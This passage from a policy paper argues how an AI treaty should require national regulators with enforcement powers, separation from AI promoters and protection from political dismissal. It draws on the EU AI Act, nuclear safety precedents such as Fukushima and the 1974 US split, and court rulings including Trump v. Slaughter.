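For states without a frontier developer, the power to exchange information may be more useful than all the other powers, because they could then ask the host state's regulator for its test results. Secrecy laws often stop officials from passing on a company's trade secrets, so each state's law would have to permit the exchange and protect the information afterwards. The OPCW's model decree makes confidentiality one of the national authority's duties for much the same reason.

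A government could misuse such broad powers. It could halt a model's release because the developer's owners support the opposition, or pass a foreign company's secrets to a domestic rival. The risk is real in any country with weak courts, and the power to halt a release is the easiest to abuse. A treaty can reduce these risks by limiting the grounds for an order to safety, requiring written reasons and giving the company a quick appeal to a court. Without the power to halt releases, the regulator could not prevent the kind of harm that justified the treaty.

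### Why a testing institute is not enough

Some governments may want to present their testing institute as their regulator, but few such institutes can act on their results. Most have only the second power in the table, and often need the developer's consent to use it. The developer can then choose which version to share and for how long. If such an institute finds that a model helps users make a biological weapon, it can tell the company, the minister or the public, but the company may still release the model.

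Defenders of these institutes reasonably reply that companies may be more open with scientists who cannot punish them. If every test could end in a fine, engineers might stop volunteering what worries them, and the regulator would learn less. A state could keep this benefit by leaving the institute as it is and giving the legal powers to another body, which would step in when a developer refused access or ignored a serious finding.

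The treaty should allow this arrangement, since a national regulator can be a group of bodies. But a state that has assigned only the power to test does not have a regulator, though testing is useful. Each state should therefore have to show which body holds each of the eight powers and which article of its law confers it. It should also have to show that the enforcing body can act on the institute's findings without new legislation.

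### One body or several

The AI Act leaves this choice to each member state, as long as the state has both kinds of authority that Article 70 requires. Market surveillance authorities supervise AI products, and notifying authorities approve and monitor the organisations that certify certain high-risk products before sale. The June 2026 update from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks what states have done, describes very different systems.

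Cyprus made its Commissioner of Communications the notifying authority, market surveillance authority and contact point. Ireland named 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities and four notifying authorities, with the enterprise minister as contact point. The Irish government planned for a new National AI Office to take over as coordinator and contact point by 2 August 2026. Finland divided the work among its existing product regulators, including those for energy, medicines, and transport and communications. The transport and communications agency is the contact point.

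Most governments prefer to divide enforcement among several bodies. Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, mapped the 27 EU states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway on 1 September 2026 and found that about two thirds had chosen this approach, while about a quarter had chosen a central body. The exact shares are uncertain because the map includes some governments' plans as well as final decisions. For instance, it classifies the Netherlands as centralised, whereas the Future of Life Institute describes a Dutch draft law with ten sectoral authorities.

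The sectoral model makes sense for AI products. A medicines agency already knows how to judge a diagnostic device, and a hospital would rather deal with one regulator than two. The sectoral approach suits frontier developers less well, because a general-purpose model belongs to no sector. A company training one in Ireland could find that none of the 15 bodies considered the training run its responsibility. The EU avoided this by having the Commission supervise general-purpose models through its AI Office. In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the AI Office also supervise AI systems whose provider had built the underlying model. Marcelin notes that researchers worry the Act's mainly decentralised design could lead to uneven enforcement.

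Splitting the work also makes it harder for a government to know what its own officials are doing. Some parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention told the OPCW that they had no full picture of their own relevant laws. The OPCW attributes this partly to poor coordination, since ministries may change a rule without telling the National Authority. With AI, similarly poor coordination could leave an incident report with an agency that does not understand it while the developer releases its next model.

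If a single body regulates all AI and its head is timid or too friendly with a developer, no other agency can step in. It would also struggle to match the specialist knowledge of a medicines or aviation regulator. It is probably better to have one lead body regulate frontier developers and sectoral regulators supervise how companies use AI in their fields. The lead body should hold the eight powers itself or be able to require another agency to use them. A treaty can require this and let each country decide the rest.

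### A new body or an existing one

An existing regulator has offices, lawyers, inspectors and usually some legal powers, so it can start work sooner. It may also be more independent, since Maggetti's study, described above, found that older agencies were more independent in practice. But managers at a telecoms regulator, for example, may treat frontier AI as a sideline, and the regulator's powers may cover only telecoms companies. A new body can hire for the task and make AI safety its main purpose, but it needs a law, offices and staff before it can start inspections.

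EU governments have mostly given AI oversight to existing institutions. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found this pattern in the 14 national plans that were public in July 2025. In June 2026, all nine states with both required authorities in place had given the work to existing agencies or ministers. Hungary chose its minister for enterprise development, which raises the problem of keeping the regulator separate from those who promote AI.

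Spain and Poland chose to create new bodies, and neither had completed its designations by then. In Poland, the lower house of parliament had only just passed the law creating the new commission. Spain had created its agency in 2023 but had yet to designate a notifying authority. France, Sweden and Germany planned to use existing agencies and were also late, so creating a new body explains only a little of the delay.

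Concentrating the work in a single authority did not clearly save time either. According to the Future of Life Institute, four of the nine states that finished had one market surveillance authority and five had several.

### What happened to the August 2025 deadline

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and gave member states until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and a contact point. Pinto found that one week before the deadline, 21 of the 27 states had not submitted an implementing law and 13 had not announced their authorities. According to Marcelin, the Commission's official list contained contact points for only eight states in March 2026.

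The Future of Life Institute counted nine states with both authorities on 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. Another 12 had a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities, and six had appointed neither. The September map has no count of completed designations, so we can't tell from it whether the number has risen since. Cabas Arráiz found some authorities in national law that were missing from the Commission's lists, so the March figure of eight may have slightly understated progress.

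Governments did better with a lighter task in the same Act, which was to list the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as ombudsmen and data protection authorities. Once listed, these bodies can request documents that the Act requires companies to keep. All 27 governments had made their lists by June 2026. States thus finished listing existing bodies long before they finished assigning enforcement powers, a contrast similar to the one in the chemical weapons record.

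The EU should have been an easy case, because its members are mostly rich, they have regulated products together for decades, and the Commission can take a late government to court. They did have much else to do. The Future of Life Institute's *The AI Act* counts 88 responsibilities at national level, 18 of them for setting up the system of governance. But a worldwide AI treaty would include many governments with fewer lawyers and no court to make them finish, and most would probably take longer.

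### Setting deadlines and using interim authorities

If a treaty sets a single date for "establishing a regulator", governments can name a body by that date and claim to have complied. Separate deadlines for naming the body, passing its law and starting work would show which steps are late. The chemical weapons and EU records both suggest that a year is enough time for most states to name a body but not to pass its law.

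A longer deadline for the law is more realistic, but several generations of frontier models could appear before the deadline passes. States that host a frontier developer should therefore have the law in place before they ratify. This would delay the treaty's entry into force if the host states were slow, and negotiators might find the delay unacceptable. But if a host state could become a full party with no legal means of controlling its developer, the other parties would get very little in return for their own commitments.

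Other states could start with an interim authority, usually an existing regulator. The chemical weapons experience shows that an interim body without legal powers cannot do the work. From its first day, an interim AI authority should have at least the power to obtain information, receive incident reports and halt a release. Some governments could grant these powers by decree or under existing product-safety law, and others would need a short emergency act. The arrangement should expire on a fixed date, because a minister who finds a weak interim body convenient has little reason to replace it.

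National laws will also need to keep up with changes to the treaty. In June 2020, new entries in the Chemical Weapons Convention's list of the most tightly controlled chemicals took effect for every party. Five years later, the changes had effect in the national law of only 82 of the 193 states, according to the OPCW. In some of these, they had applied automatically, without an amendment to national law. Another 12 states were still amending their rules, and the remaining 99 had either not acted or not reported. An AI treaty's technical thresholds will need to be revised much more often than a list of chemicals does. National laws should therefore adopt the treaty's thresholds along with any later amendments, or let the regulator update them by order where the constitution forbids automatic changes.

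## Separating the regulator from those who promote or build AI

Some governments have given AI oversight to ministries that also promote the AI industry. An official there who wants to halt a release has to persuade a superior whose success depends partly on releases going ahead. Nuclear regulators faced the same conflict for decades. Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety addresses it with the "effective separation" test introduced above.

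### How the phrase entered the nuclear treaty

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, hosted the negotiations for the nuclear safety convention in the years after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. According to *International convention on nuclear safety*, by Jankowitsch and Flakus, a group of legal and technical experts met seven times between May 1992 and February 1994. The experts took the main duties from safety principles that the IAEA was already drafting. At their second meeting they agreed on a treaty with an "incentive character", meaning it would encourage states to improve through reports and peer review.

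The final conference adopted the experts' wording on separation unchanged. The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), the official record, contains the experts' draft, the adopted text and 14 formal proposals from delegations, on matters from translation costs to military attacks on reactors. None of the proposals concerned the separation paragraph. The paragraph's soft wording, "shall take the appropriate steps to ensure", appears in nearly every article on safety, so it doesn't point to any special reluctance about separation.

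Agreement may have come easily because each government could believe it already complied. India's delegate told the conference that the country had set up a regulatory board and that its nuclear installations were under "competent and independent assessment". Yet the board answered to India's Atomic Energy Commission, whose chairman also ran the government department responsible for building nuclear plants. In 2012, India's national auditor criticised the board's subordinate legal status.

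The convention's preamble refers the parties to international safety guidelines, and most of the meaning of "effective separation" comes from the IAEA's standards. The main standard, GSR Part 1, requires governments to make the regulator effectively independent in its safety decisions and functionally separate from any entity whose responsibilities or interests could unduly influence those decisions. If a government department runs a nuclear facility, the regulator must be independent of that department too. The regulator's staff must have no interest in the facilities beyond what their work requires, and the government must not give the regulator other duties that conflict with safety.

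### Functions and organisation charts

In a 2018 guide to applying these requirements, the IAEA says the main purpose of independence is to let regulators make judgements and take enforcement action without unwarranted pressure from interests that may conflict with safety. It accepts that no regulator can be fully independent, because each works within a national legal and budgetary system. The convention compares the functions of regulator and promoter rather than looking for any link between them, a test every state would fail. A reviewer therefore has to trace each decision and find out who can change it.

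If the director of an AI safety agency needs the digital minister's consent before ordering a developer to delay a release, the minister effectively controls that decision, even if the agency has its own building. An office inside the ministry could be better separated, provided its head signed orders alone and published the reasons. Control over a regulator's budget can have the same effect as a veto, which is why the IAEA advises that no part of government responsible for promoting or operating nuclear technology should decide or approve the nuclear regulator's budget.

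A regulator needs procedures to put legal rules on independence into practice. *Independence in Regulatory Decision Making* (2003), by INSAG, an expert group that advises the IAEA, says governments should put the basic principles of regulatory independence into law and regulators should follow them up with systematic quality management. For an AI regulator, this could mean recording who changed a draft decision and why.

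The regulator's own mission can also include promotion. According to the Future of Life Institute, Poland's planned AI authority is called the Commission on Development and Safety of AI. The name is weak evidence of the commission's mandate, but a law that told it both to promote AI development and to regulate safety would combine the functions that the nuclear treaty separates.

### Three strengths of separation

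Suppose a developer promises to build a large data centre, and the digital minister stands beside the developer's chief executive at the announcement. A month later, government testers find that the company's new model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, and they want to delay its release.

In the weakest arrangement, a different decision-maker inside the same ministry handles the case. The head of the supervision division signs the order, and the head of the investment division has no say in it. Both still report to the minister, who has just praised the company and influences their promotions.

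A separate agency under the same minister is stronger, because its head has legal powers, staff and a reputation of their own. Norway plans roughly this arrangement. Its communications authority will coordinate supervision under the AI Act, while AI Norway, a unit that advises on AI and connects companies with researchers, is part of the government's digitalisation agency. Both agencies answer to the digitalisation ministry. A minister who oversees both may still be able to choose the supervisor's head or restrict its budget, but an attempt to stop a particular order is harder to hide.

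In the strongest arrangement, the regulator's head answers to parliament or to a minister with no duty to promote AI. The digital minister can publicly oppose a regulatory delay but has no authority over anyone who decides it. Even then, the chains of command for regulating and promoting AI usually meet at the head of government, so the protection is rarely complete.

### The American split of 1974

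Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946. A 1954 law made its five commissioners responsible for both encouraging and licensing private nuclear power.

The commission recognised the conflict early, and in 1961 it removed its licensing staff from the control of the general manager, who ran the promotional programmes, and had their director report directly to the commissioners. This was the weakest kind of separation, and the licensing staff still depended on the promotional side for knowledge. The commission's reactor development division controlled most safety research, and its leaders gave priority to a new type of reactor, the breeder. At public hearings in 1972 and 1973, scientists from the commission's own laboratories said they doubted the emergency cooling standards it was defending.

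The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. Licensing and inspection went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. Reactor development, the laboratories and the weapons programme went to an energy research agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The Act also gave the NRC its own research office to address the regulator's dependence on the development side for research, which the 1961 reform had left in place. The split also suited those promoting nuclear power, because the oil crisis had made a single energy research agency attractive. When the United States later joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, it needed no new legislation to comply.

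Attitudes changed slowly after the split. Many of the NRC's staff had come from the old commission, and President Carter's inquiry into the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island found that the commission's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC's practices. A state that separates its AI regulator by transferring a division from the digital ministry should expect the ministry's outlook to persist for some years.

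Some of the nuclear industry's supporters have come to value this separation. Greenwald (2026), who heads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that campaigns for new nuclear power, argues that public trust in the NRC rests partly on its separation from the Energy Department. She describes an NRC licence as a credible seal of approval that also helps American companies sell technology abroad. A licence from a trusted regulator might help AI developers in a similar way, although buyers of AI models don't yet look for one.

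Greenwald also describes how the separation has come under strain even though the 1974 Act has not been repealed. Since 2025, a White House office has reviewed the NRC's rules for the first time, and the public can no longer see the draft rules sent to the commissioners or their votes on them. Another executive order requires a major rewrite of the regulations by the end of 2026. The agency began 2025 with about 2,800 staff, and during the year more than 400 left and 63 joined. The organisation chart does not show the change, because the Energy Department still has no formal say over a licence, but the president directs both that department and the office reviewing the regulator's rules.

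### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan created its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency in 2001. The agency had its own name, director-general and staff, but it was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, and another division of that ministry promoted nuclear power. Legally, the industry minister granted the licences. Officials moved between the agency and other parts of the ministry during their careers. A Nuclear Safety Commission in the prime minister's Cabinet Office gave a second opinion but could not give orders to the power companies.

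In June 2007 the IAEA sent a team of foreign experts to examine these arrangements. The team concluded that the safety agency was effectively independent of the ministry's energy arm, in line with the IAEA's requirements. Its only suggestion on this point was that Japanese law could reflect that independence more clearly. It also asked for a clearer division of roles between the agency and the Nuclear Safety Commission.

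Less than four years later, in March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament set up an independent inquiry, which interviewed more than a thousand people. Its July 2012 report called the accident man-made and "the result of collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO", the plant's operator.

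The inquiry found two problems that the 2007 team had missed. First, regulators had told the power companies that they need not plan for a long loss of all electrical power, then asked the companies to write the justification. Second, the regulators and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause such a loss, but the regulators never made TEPCO act. According to the inquiry, the companies used their greater knowledge to shape or postpone rules, and the safety agency found it harder to resist because it was part of a ministry that promoted nuclear power.

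Nobody can show that a better-separated agency would have ordered stronger defences in time. Independent regulators also overlook rare dangers, and the inquiry heavily blamed TEPCO's own management. Still, the case is the clearest evidence available on what a treaty reviewer should look for. The 2007 team judged the arrangement compatible with the international standard while, on the inquiry's evidence, the companies were prevailing on the most important decisions. The team would have learned more by reading a sample of past decisions and asking who had drafted them than it could from the agency's legal position.

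Japan moved to the strongest form of separation in September 2012, when a new Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced both the safety agency and the Nuclear Safety Commission. The authority is attached to the environment ministry, and parliament must approve its five commissioners. Under the law, staff should not return to ministries that promote nuclear power, though exceptions were allowed during the first five years. In its first formal refusal of a restart, the authority blocked a reactor at Tsuruga in November 2024 because of a possible active fault beneath it.

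Separating the regulator from the industry ministry did not end private contact between them. In December 2022, after outside campaigners exposed the contacts, the authority acknowledged that its staff had held several undisclosed meetings with ministry officials about extending the lives of reactors. It then promised to keep records of such meetings.

This evidence comes from only two countries, and both reformed for several reasons at once. But in each country, the regulator had its own staff and title and was still too close to promoters who shared its leadership. An AI treaty should therefore require the strongest form of separation from states that host a frontier developer. Other states could use a separate agency under the same minister as the promoters, since a lenient decision there usually endangers fewer people abroad.

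### When the state promotes, invests, buys and fights with AI

Governments have more kinds of stake in AI than most had in nuclear power, and one government can hold all of them at once.

The most familiar conflict of interest is between regulating AI and promoting it. Britain set up its AI Security Institute inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also works to attract AI investment. That matters little while the institute only tests models. If Parliament gave it the power to halt a release without moving it out of the department, Britain would have the weakest form of separation. The European Commission's AI Office, created in 2024, also combines the two roles, with units for compliance and safety alongside units for AI innovation and for excellence in AI and robotics. The regulatory and promotional units would need at least different decision-makers, and under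 the nuclear wording probably different organisations.

State investment creates a more direct conflict, as Edwards and Waverman's telephone study suggested. In Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed has chaired the AI company G42, the state-backed investor MGX and the council that sets AI policy. A regulator that answered to that council would supervise the council chairman's companies.

A state that buys AI can be harmed by its own regulator's decisions. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. An order to withdraw one of their models could interrupt the department's work, which gives its officials a reason to oppose the order that is unrelated to the model's safety. The nuclear treaty largely avoids this problem by covering only civil power plants, although India argued at the 1994 conference for including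 military ones. An AI treaty can't separate civil from military uses as easily, because a developer may sell versions of the same model to a hospital and to an army. The defence ministry should be able to tell the regulator in writing how a halt would affect its work, but it should not have a vote on the safety of a civilian release.

Copying the nuclear phrase "promotion or utilization" would go too far. Tax offices, courts and schools all use AI, so a literal reading would require the regulator to be independent of every part of government, which is impossible. It would be better to name the bodies with a stake in the regulator's decisions: those with a duty to expand the AI industry, those that own or finance developers, and those that depend so heavily on a developer's models that a halt would disrupt their main work.

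Even states without an AI developer should have to meet some version of the test, because their governments may be eager to attract their first. The nuclear convention had 95 parties in April 2024, many of them without a nuclear plant. According to the IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024), parties with no plant in operation or planned can submit a short report, but it should still cover Article 8.

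### Choices under the EU AI Act

Hungary has gone furthest in combining the jobs of regulating and promoting AI. The Future of Life Institute reports that a 2025 decree made the Minister for Enterprise Development both the market surveillance authority and the contact point. The minister holds the legal power personally, so there is no separate decision-maker even within the ministry. Assigning the daily work to an official would not help if the minister could overrule that official. If the minister's duties match the title, this arrangement would fail the nuclear test. It may still satisfy Article 70 of the AI Act, which does not mention promoters. The immediate danger to other countries is small, since Hungary hosts no frontier developer and its authority deals with AI products.

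Ireland's enterprise minister is responsible for IDA Ireland, the state agency that persuades foreign technology companies to locate in the country, and also has two roles in AI regulation. The minister is one of four notifying authorities and so helps decide which organisations may certify high-risk products. A minister who wanted products on the market quickly could approve lenient certifiers. The other role, as contact point, creates little conflict because it involves passing on information. Whether the planned National AI Office reduces this conflict depends on who appoints its head and who can change its decisions.

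The choice of authorities to oversee certification raises similar doubts in Lithuania and Finland. Lithuania's notifying authority is its Innovation Agency, which ordinarily supports innovative companies. In Finland, the economy ministry is one of four notifying authorities.

Italy's 2025 law assigns regulation to two government agencies, with the National Cybersecurity Agency as the market surveillance authority and the Agency for Digital Italy as the notifying authority. The law also tasks the digital agency with promoting AI innovation and development, and gives the cybersecurity agency a similar task for the security side of AI. Under the nuclear wording, combining regulation with promotion would be a more serious defect than the agencies' closeness to the government.

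Italian press reports described a narrower complaint from the European Commission in November 2024, when Italy's law was still a draft. The AI Act sets a higher standard of independence, equal to that of data protection authorities, for bodies that supervise certain high-risk systems, such as those used by police, border officials and courts. The Commission reportedly reminded Italy of that standard. This reminder was not a ruling that government agencies can't supervise AI, and the final Italian law kept both agencies.

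### Separation from the companies

A treaty clause also has to cover influence from companies, which in Japan worked together with the ministry's.

Shareholdings are the easiest conflict to prevent. The NRC keeps a list of companies whose shares many of its employees are forbidden to own. An AI regulator's list would have to include chipmakers and cloud companies as well as developers. It would also have to cover shares that are not publicly traded, because engineers who leave a developer may keep a stake worth many years' salary at the regulator. A recruit who can't sell such a stake should take no part in decisions about that company or its rivals, since blocking a rival's model could raise the value of the shares.

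Secondments, in which a company lends an employee to the regulator, are harder to judge. An engineer on loan can explain how a training run works far better than a lawyer can. But the company still decides the engineer's next promotion, and the engineer may see a competitor's secrets. The regulator could reasonably have seconded engineers teach its staff but keep them away from active cases.

A cooling-off period bars people from moving directly between a regulator and the industry it oversees. After Fukushima, the Japanese government issued a guideline against appointing commissioners who had worked for nuclear companies in the previous three years. A later government set it aside in 2014, when it chose a nuclear engineer with recent industry links. Such rules therefore belong in the statute. For AI, three years could deter most good candidates. One year might be enough for testers leaving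 the regulator, who would still be paid by it during that time, because frontier models change so quickly that knowledge of a particular test soon goes out of date. The regulator's head should probably wait longer, since the promise of an industry job could affect years of decisions.

A regulator's dependence on developers for access and equipment gets less attention, though it may matter more. If a regulator can test a model only with the company's consent, its staff will learn to avoid findings that might end the cooperation. A legal right of access removes that pressure. If the tests run on the developer's computers, the company can see which dangers the testers are looking for and train its next model to pass. Renting computers elsewhere helps only partly, because the largest cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, develop advanced models or own stakes in companies that do. A state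 could give its regulator time on a public supercomputer, or require confidentiality in the rental contract and use more than one supplier.

The same caution applies to the regulator's own use of AI. If its staff relied on a developer's model to read that developer's safety documents, they would have little way of noticing what the model left out.

### Whether separation costs expertise

Most people who know how to build frontier models work for AI companies, and much of what governments know about AI is in the ministries that promote it. A regulator kept apart from both could be independent and still make bad decisions. It might order a useless test, or miss a dangerous capability that the company's engineers could have pointed out.

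Japan's experience weakens this objection. Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that knew the most about nuclear power, exchanged staff with it and talked constantly to nuclear companies, yet it relied on those companies for technical arguments. Its access to experts didn't enable it to check what they said.

The IAEA treats technical expertise as part of independence. Its guide advises regulators to employ enough experts of their own to decide when they need outside help and to judge the advice they receive. Outside advisers must be impartial, and the regulator should not delegate its core functions to them. The guide also states that independence does not imply an adversarial relationship with companies, so the regulator can hold regular technical meetings with them. It should avoid doing a company's safety work, because it would later have to judge the result.

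The American nuclear regulator still commissions research from national laboratories that belong to the Energy Department, subject to conflict-of-interest rules. An AI regulator could do the same with a defence laboratory whose staff are the only people cleared to test a model on weapons. The regulator would set the questions, receive the complete results and make the decision. It could also hire from industry and remain separate. Paul Christiano, the first head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, had previously worked at OpenAI.

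Some of the cost remains because the regulator has to pay for the same kinds of specialists that another part of government already employs. A small country may not have enough of them for two teams. This is a good reason to share staff or use another country's tests, but a much weaker reason to let the investment ministry decide whether a model is safe.

### Questions for judging a regulator

In a state that hosts a frontier developer, the regulator should fail the test if the answer to any of the first five questions is bad. A bad answer to the sixth usually means the staff rules need correcting. A bad answer to the seventh can't be held against a new regulator, but for an older one this question may be the most revealing.

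1. Who signs an order to halt a release, and can anyone who promotes, finances or buys AI change or delay it?
2. Does any law give the regulator itself the task of expanding the AI industry?
3. Does a promotional body decide the regulator's budget, or the careers of its staff?
4. If the state owns part of a developer or depends on its models, can the ministry concerned do more than submit its views in writing?
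5. Can the regulator obtain a model without the developer's consent, and test it on computers that the developer does not control?
6. Can staff own shares in companies affected by their decisions, or move straight to a job at one?
7. When did the regulator last refuse something that a developer and a minister both wanted, and did the refusal stand?

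## Protecting the regulator from government direction

A regulator outside the digital ministry still has a president or prime minister above it. If it halts a model that the head of government wants released, the government could order it to lift the halt, dismiss the regulator's head, leave board seats empty, or wait for an inconvenient official's term to expire. A treaty clause could require national laws to guard against each of these, but the two main host states would have trouble accepting the strongest safeguards. The US Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that Congress cannot limit the dismissal of commissioners who exercise executive power, and China's main AI regulator is also an office of the ruling party.

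### Safeguards a clause can name

Appointment rules usually give more than one person a say. US presidents need the Senate's consent to appoint commissioners, and the Japanese government needs parliament's approval for its nuclear regulators. Such rules are probably the weakest safeguard, since a government with a secure majority can still appoint an ally.

A fixed term of five to seven years outlasts most governments, and staggered terms stop a new government from replacing the whole board at once. A head who hopes to be reappointed has a reason to please the government towards the end of the first term, so a single longer term is safer than a renewable one.

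Fixed terms offer little protection if the government can end them early. Laws on dismissal therefore list the permitted grounds, typically serious misconduct or inability to do the job, and the better ones also require notice and a hearing. Linda Keen had no such protection as president of Canada's nuclear regulator. In late 2007 the regulator would not let a reactor at Chalk River restart until its operator had connected two cooling pumps to an emergency power supply. The reactor made a large share of the world's medical isotopes, and hospitals began to run short. Parliament quickly passed a law allowing a restart without the regulator's approval. A month later the government removed Keen as president, and in 2009 a federal court held that she had served in that role at the government's pleasure.

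An AI regulator could face similar pressure if it halted a model that hospitals relied on. Canada's politicians passed the emergency law openly, and voters could hold them accountable for it, so a treaty could reasonably allow something similar. The dismissal did more lasting damage, because it showed every later head of the regulator that an unpopular decision might lose them the job.

An international court can sometimes protect an official directly. Under EU law, the governor of a national central bank who loses office can appeal to the EU Court of Justice. In 2018 Latvian investigators detained the country's central bank governor on suspicion of bribery and barred him from his duties. The court annulled the ban a year later because Latvia had not supplied enough evidence for it. An AI treaty is unlikely to have such a court, but it could at least require a government to notify the other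 parties of any early dismissal and give its reasons.

The EU's rules for central banks are a good template for a ban on instructions. The banks may not seek or take instructions from governments, and governments undertake not to try to influence them. A minister who phones an official to sway a decision therefore breaks the rule even if the official ignores the request. The ban should cover decisions about particular AI models and leave the government free to set the acceptable level of risk in public.

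The regulator should hire and direct its own staff, and decide how to spend its budget once parliament has approved the total. Without this control, the head of the regulator may be unable to carry out a decision even if nobody has formally overruled it.

Published reasons make pressure easier to detect. If the regulator's scientists wrote that a release should be halted, and the regulator's head allowed it a day after meeting a minister, outsiders could at least ask why. Courts can also overturn decisions that are poorly explained. In 1983 the US Supreme Court rejected the repeal of a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because the road safety agency had not adequately explained why it changed its mind. But courts can act only if someone sues, and developers will challenge halts far more often than anyone challenges a decision to allow a release.

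Parliament can question the regulator's head about a decision and compare the explanation with the record. Members of parliament also face political pressure, so they should review decisions only after the regulator has made them and stay out of pending cases.

### What "complete independence" came to mean

Treaties often compress these safeguards into two or three words. A 2002 protocol to the UN Convention against Torture requires states to guarantee the "functional independence" of the national bodies that visit prisons. The Council of Europe's AI convention uses the phrase "independently and impartially". A 2001 Council of Europe protocol on data protection uses "complete independence", as did the EU's 1995 data protection directive.

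The third phrase is now by far the strongest, mainly because the EU Court of Justice explained it in three judgments on the directive, in cases the European Commission brought against Germany, Austria and Hungary.

In March 2010 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the German authorities that checked how private companies handled personal data were not independent enough (case C-518/07). State governments oversaw these authorities and could cancel their decisions. Germany argued that the authorities had to be independent only of the companies, and that government oversight kept them answerable to voters. The advocate general, who advises the court, recommended dismissing the case. The judges instead held that the mere risk of political influence was enough to breach the EU's data protection directive, because an authority might adjust its decisions in advance to what it expected the government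 to want. They added that a government might favour companies that were economically important to its region, which is the main worry about a state that hosts a frontier AI developer.

The court also rejected the argument that democracy requires a minister to oversee the authority. It reasoned that parliament could still choose the authority's leaders, define its powers and require reports, and that courts could review its decisions.

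Austria's law already said that members of its data protection commission took no instructions. In October 2012 the EU Court of Justice held that this functional independence was necessary but not sufficient (C-614/10). The member who managed the commission's daily work was a Federal Chancellery official, and superiors there could affect that official's career. The commission's staff also belonged to the Chancellery, and the Chancellor had a right to information about all the commission's work at any time. The court accepted that the commission's funding could come through a ministry's budget, provided this did not compromise its independence.

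Hungary replaced its data protection commissioner with a new authority in January 2012, almost three years before the commissioner's six-year term was due to end. The government argued that it was free to reorganise its institutions. The EU Court of Justice agreed in April 2014, but held that Hungary should have let the commissioner serve the full term (C-288/12). An AI treaty that only listed grounds for dismissal would not cover this tactic, because Hungary abolished the post rather than dismissing the person. The judgment came more than two years after the commissioner left office, too late to help.

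These judgments give drafters a good list of loopholes to close, but without such a court, each party to an AI treaty would interpret "complete independence" for itself. EU legislators later wrote much of the detail into the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016, including terms of at least four years, dismissal only for serious misconduct or unfitness, and staff chosen by the authority itself. An AI treaty would need that level of detail from the start.

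### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The US Supreme Court has reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and he alleged none of these. Rebecca Slaughter, one of the two, sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Court voted six to three to strike down the limit on dismissal. It also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners and, by extension, members of similar bodies.

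Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that because the Constitution vests "the executive Power" in one president, officials who carry out the law use that power on the president's behalf. He concluded that Congress may not protect these officials from removal, because voters can hold the president responsible for them only if the president can remove them. He also doubted that protection produces neutral experts, and argued that it often makes officials more subservient to Congress. In the majority's view, the FTC clearly exercised executive power because it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court.

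Justice Sotomayor's dissent pointed out that the Constitution does not mention removal and that independent commissions date back to 1887. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the dissent also argued that early American writers disagreed far more about removal than the majority admitted.

Both the European and the American judges wanted officials to answer to voters. The Europeans thought that a parliament, the courts and regular reports were enough, while the American majority insisted on a chain of command that ends with an elected president. Negotiators cannot settle that disagreement in a treaty, because American law has been clear since a 1957 decision that a treaty cannot free the government from constitutional limits. Under international law, however, a national constitution is generally no excuse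 for breaking a treaty. If a clause required that officials be protected from dismissal, the United States would have to refuse to join, exempt itself from the clause, or join knowing that it could not comply.

The ruling formally concerned only the FTC, but its test would almost certainly cover an AI regulator. According to the Congressional Research Service, the majority held that an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". Halting a release or fining a developer would meet that description.

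### The Federal Reserve exception and what remains open

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court protected a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), a law firm's account of both rulings, reports that the president tried to dismiss Lisa Cook in August 2025 over alleged mortgage fraud, which she denied. The court voted five to four to leave in place an order that kept her in office, holding that she was entitled to notice and a chance to respond. The ruling is interim, so the president may try again with proper procedure, and lower courts have yet to decide whether the allegations would justify dismissal.

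The majority based the exception on a long American tradition of shielding central banks from politics. NPR's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure* (2026) reports that Roberts also cited the "ruinous financial panics" that followed when the country last gave up an independent bank. Congress could argue that frontier AI carries risks at least as serious, but severity alone would probably not be enough. AI regulation has no comparable history, and the dissenters in *Slaughter* complained that the majority never explained why monetary policy alone deserved special treatment.

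The court left open how far the president can control lower-ranking officials appointed by an agency's head, the position of judges on specialised courts, and the exact limits of executive power. Those limits could matter for AI, because the majority accepted that some federal offices carry no executive power at all. Congress might therefore be able to protect the members of a scientific panel that tests models and publishes its findings, while the president keeps control of a commission that issues orders. The panel could not stop a release, but the president's appointees would have to overrule it in public. No court has ruled on such a design for AI.

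### What Congress can still require

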